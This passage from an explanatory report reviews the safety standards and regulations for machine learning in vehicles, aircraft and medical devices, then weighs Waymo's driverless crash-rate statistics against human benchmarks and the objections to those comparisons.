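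A fallback can also fail because many cars need it at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could proceed. The number of requests caused delays, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be able to fly and land.

### The rules in late 2026

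Carmakers mainly use four documents, which are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault in this sense, because it is working as its developers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, where harm comes from a design that is inadequate for the conditions, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. It does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under cybersecurity standards.

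ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies both approaches to machine learning and covers the choice of training data, testing and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with independent assessment and lists many hazards and pitfalls that the builder must address. It sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

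The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them and test the trained network's stability. The guidance also includes an ethical assessment that covers unfair bias and data protection. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

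The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of medical AI report performance separately for groups such as women and older patients. It also lists poisoned data, evasion and model inversion among the security threats. The agency's December 2024 guidance on planned changes lets a maker describe future updates and the tests they must pass, then install those updates without a new application. Both documents are recommendations, but a maker that ignores them may find approval harder to get.

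The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers to look for biases that could harm health and safety or lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality as threats, and mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness.

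| Rules | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only hardware and software faults | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Difficult conditions, but not attacks | Only where it affects injuries | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unfamiliar inputs and gaps in data | Only where it affects injuries | No |
| UL 4600 | Yes, within the safety case | Only where it affects injuries | No |
| European aviation guidance | Yes | Yes, in the ethical assessment | Yes, in the ethical assessment |
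| US medical guidance | Yes, including attacks | Performance by group | Partly, as a security threat |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, including attacks | Bias in the data | Partly, as a security threat |

Articles 10 and 15 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Under the 2024 text, the second group includes many medical devices. Cars and aircraft do not have to meet the two articles directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under vehicle and aviation law.

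Nobody has yet settled what "appropriate" robustness means in numbers. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply, but the European Parliament says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

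A fleet's crash record measures how safely the network works together with its sensors, monitors, fallbacks and remote staff. Waymo's record is good, even though its cars have made the errors with school buses and construction zones described earlier.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent less frequent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Its serious-injury crashes were 85 per cent less frequent, but there were so few that the interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent.

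Waymo has since applied the same methods to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. In the table, "expected" is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
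| Any injury | About 156 | About 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 50 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 6 | 81 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 13 | 340 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle rear-ending another | 73 | 139 | 48% | 34–59% |

By September 2026, Waymo was reporting 271 million miles driven and 841 fewer injury crashes than expected (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Its fleet has therefore only just driven about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, and it used many versions of the software over that distance.

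Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, so their study is a useful check on Waymo's. They read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each crash to the police. For 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68 per cent, with a range of about 60 to 76 per cent when chance variation in the count of 64 is included.

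IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a 4 per cent higher rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what people report to the police may explain part of the variation between cities.

### Objections to the comparisons

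Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.91 to about 2.66 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 73 per cent lower, compared with 82 per cent lower with the correction.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify these descriptions and compared the results with the fixed fields in the same reports. In 46 per cent of the crashes for which a field named a police agency, the model classified the crash as one nobody would have reported, because the description never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes.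 But the difference between Waymo and human drivers would disappear only if they had missed about 140, more than twice as many as they counted.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for comparisons of injuries, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44 per cent when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger. Empty cars cannot explain why Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians or have fewer crashes overall.

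Treating towing as a sign of a severe crash overstates how many severe crashes driverless cars have. Operators tow a driverless car whenever it cannot resume driving itself, often because of slight damage to a sensor. In Jang's data, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human drivers' cars. This is evidence against some critics' view that driverless cars brake abruptly and so cause other drivers to run into them. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers' cars did.

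A safety comparison also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Streetsblog USA calls the average driver far too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, but it has compared its software with a model of such a driver in separate research. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether the cars reduce injuries today, but a regulator deciding how safe they ought to be could reasonably demand more.

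The data also don't cover all conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, and its cities have had little snow. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends, but that researchers have lacked data on mileage by hour of day. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the usual comparison understates their safety advantage.

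Companies other than Waymo do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang avoided needing mileage by looking only at rear-end crashes and comparing how often cars hit another vehicle with how often they were hit. Human drivers do both about equally often, whereas driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was similar, at one to seven, but the 95 per cent interval ran from zero to nearly one hit for every two times they were hit. Waymo's good results are therefore little evidence about other companies' cars.

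A low crash rate also cannot show that a fleet would withstand a deliberate attack, since few people, if any, have tried to make its cars crash. The rate provides no evidence about privacy and very little about fairness. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, but six pedestrian injury crashes are too few to show whether children face a higher risk than adults. At the present rate, Waymo would need to drive about 3.7 billion miles to record 100 such crashes.
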